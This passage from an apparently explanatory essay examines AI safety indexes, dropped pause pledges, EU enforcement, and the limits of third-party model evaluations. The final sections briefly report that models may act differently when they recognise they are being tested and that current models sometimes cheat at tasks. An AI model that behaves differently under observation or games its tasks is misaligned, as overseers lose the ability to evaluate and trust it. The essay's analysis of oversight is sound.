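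The index also depends heavily on the experts' judgement. They chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which has been in a public dispute with OpenAI. The institute chose the panel but did not grade the companies itself.

NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral lets people download and modify its models, so it has less control over how they use them. That is a fair objection to some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had still not published the policy it had promised in Seoul. Meta also releases downloadable models, and it published its policy. Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's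 survey, so they may have lost credit for practices they have not published.

### Dropping the promise to pause

A company's promise to pause AI development is most useful when keeping it would hurt the company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to stop developing more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

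Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company might not make anyone safer. If careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most advanced models and the careful ones will have less influence.

Reviewers for the index complained of a "moving goalpost", and the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. The institute also reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their own promises to pause, and that some of the new conditions depended on competitors. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

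Anthropic's argument depends partly on whether a second dangerous model increases the total risk. Suppose two companies each have a model with a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe in a given year, and the two risks are independent. The combined risk is about 4%, so if one company pauses alone, it cuts the risk in half. But if criminals need only one such model and would use whichever was available, a pause by one company would achieve little. It could also do harm if the other company had weaker safeguards and gained customers from the pause.

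Even if the argument is right for one company, it works badly when every company adopts it. If three companies are level, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, whatever its test results. Each company could instead promise to pause if the others do, with outsiders checking all three. That would address Anthropic's worry without giving each company an excuse to continue.

The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to hold back any model whose risks a company cannot keep below its own limits. That promise did not depend on what competitors were doing.

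If researchers measured adherence only against a company's current policy, commitments the company had dropped would no longer count, so measured adherence could rise while precautions got weaker. Some changes are reasonable, since a policy from 2023 may require a test that is no longer informative. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a list of changes with reasons, so that outsiders can judge whether a revision improves or weakens the policy.

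The law can make this problem worse. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published policy, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A company worried about the fine can follow its policy more carefully or write one that is harder to violate.

### From promises to legal checks

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so it no longer has to rely on what companies choose to publish. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

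One set of requests covered safety, including security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

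If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can take stronger steps:

1. It can evaluate the model itself.
2. It can require the company to fix problems.
3. In serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU.

A company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whereas silence in an academic study only lowers its score.

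By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. (The Future of Life Institute publishes the newsletter.)

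OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places in all three assessments, so a high score doesn't mean that a company will avoid incidents. The scores may still be useful. These companies build some of the most powerful models, which can do more damage when something goes wrong, and companies that publish more may also disclose more incidents.

In an open letter to EU leaders, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including Russell, called for the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. This suggests that the Commission had not yet used those powers. They also pointed out that the strictest duties still rely on companies' own declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check them. This is a sensible priority, since in Gujarat the regulator could not trust auditors'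 reports until independent engineers repeated some of the measurements.

### How much access evaluators get

Outside evaluators are the nearest equivalent to those engineers, but AI companies largely decide what the evaluators can see and for how long. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the case of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

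Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator who insists on a month may get no access, and the company can invite someone less demanding.

Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how thorough it must be. According to NPR, no such laws exist, and the EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU code have agreed to use outside evaluators in most cases, but this does not guarantee the evaluators enough time to do the work properly.

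In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. This should let them see far more than a visitor could by asking a list of questions over four days. But Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. Neither company's press release mentioned this as a possible conflict of interest, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

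### Who pays them

An evaluator can depend on AI companies without taking their money. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, says it does not accept payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products. It also discloses that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. METR shares a building with some of the companies' staff, and some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with company employees.

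Paying evaluators from a central fund, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors, would therefore solve only part of the problem. A company could still punish a harsh report by refusing the evaluator access to its next model. Evaluators would also need a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

Complete independence from AI companies may not be realistic for evaluators yet. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and people who understand the most advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. METR has a policy to balance the skills it needs against possible bias.

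In *Schellman CEO* (2026), an opinion article in Fortune, Avani Desai points out that the White House Accord requires an independent assessment but does not define who is qualified to do one, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both comply, one with a thorough investigation and the other with a brief review by a firm that had helped design its safeguards. Desai proposes minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. She has an interest in this remedy because she runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, but anyone can check her criticism against the Accord's one-page text.

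### What their tests can establish

A test can show that a model can do something dangerous. If an evaluator gets a model to break into a secure computer, the company can't claim that the model lacks the skill. Showing that a model is safe is much harder, because the evaluator may have missed the prompt or situation that would have made it act dangerously.

If an evaluator runs 100 tests a day and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75% after four days and about 0.15% after 20 days, at 95% confidence. SecureBio's shortage of time therefore matters, but even after 20 days of testing without a failure, there could still be up to 1,500 failures in a million uses.

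Those limits apply only if people use the model the way the evaluator did. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings tested. This gets harder when models use other software or work together, because many more things can vary.

The limits also depend on the assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models are getting so good at recognising their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. A surgical team may also follow a checklist more carefully when observed, but researchers can check the patients' records later, whereas an evaluator who leaves before a model's release has no such records.

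Evaluations can still answer narrower questions. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. That eases one of the worst fears, though a model that cheats only to finish its task can still do damage.
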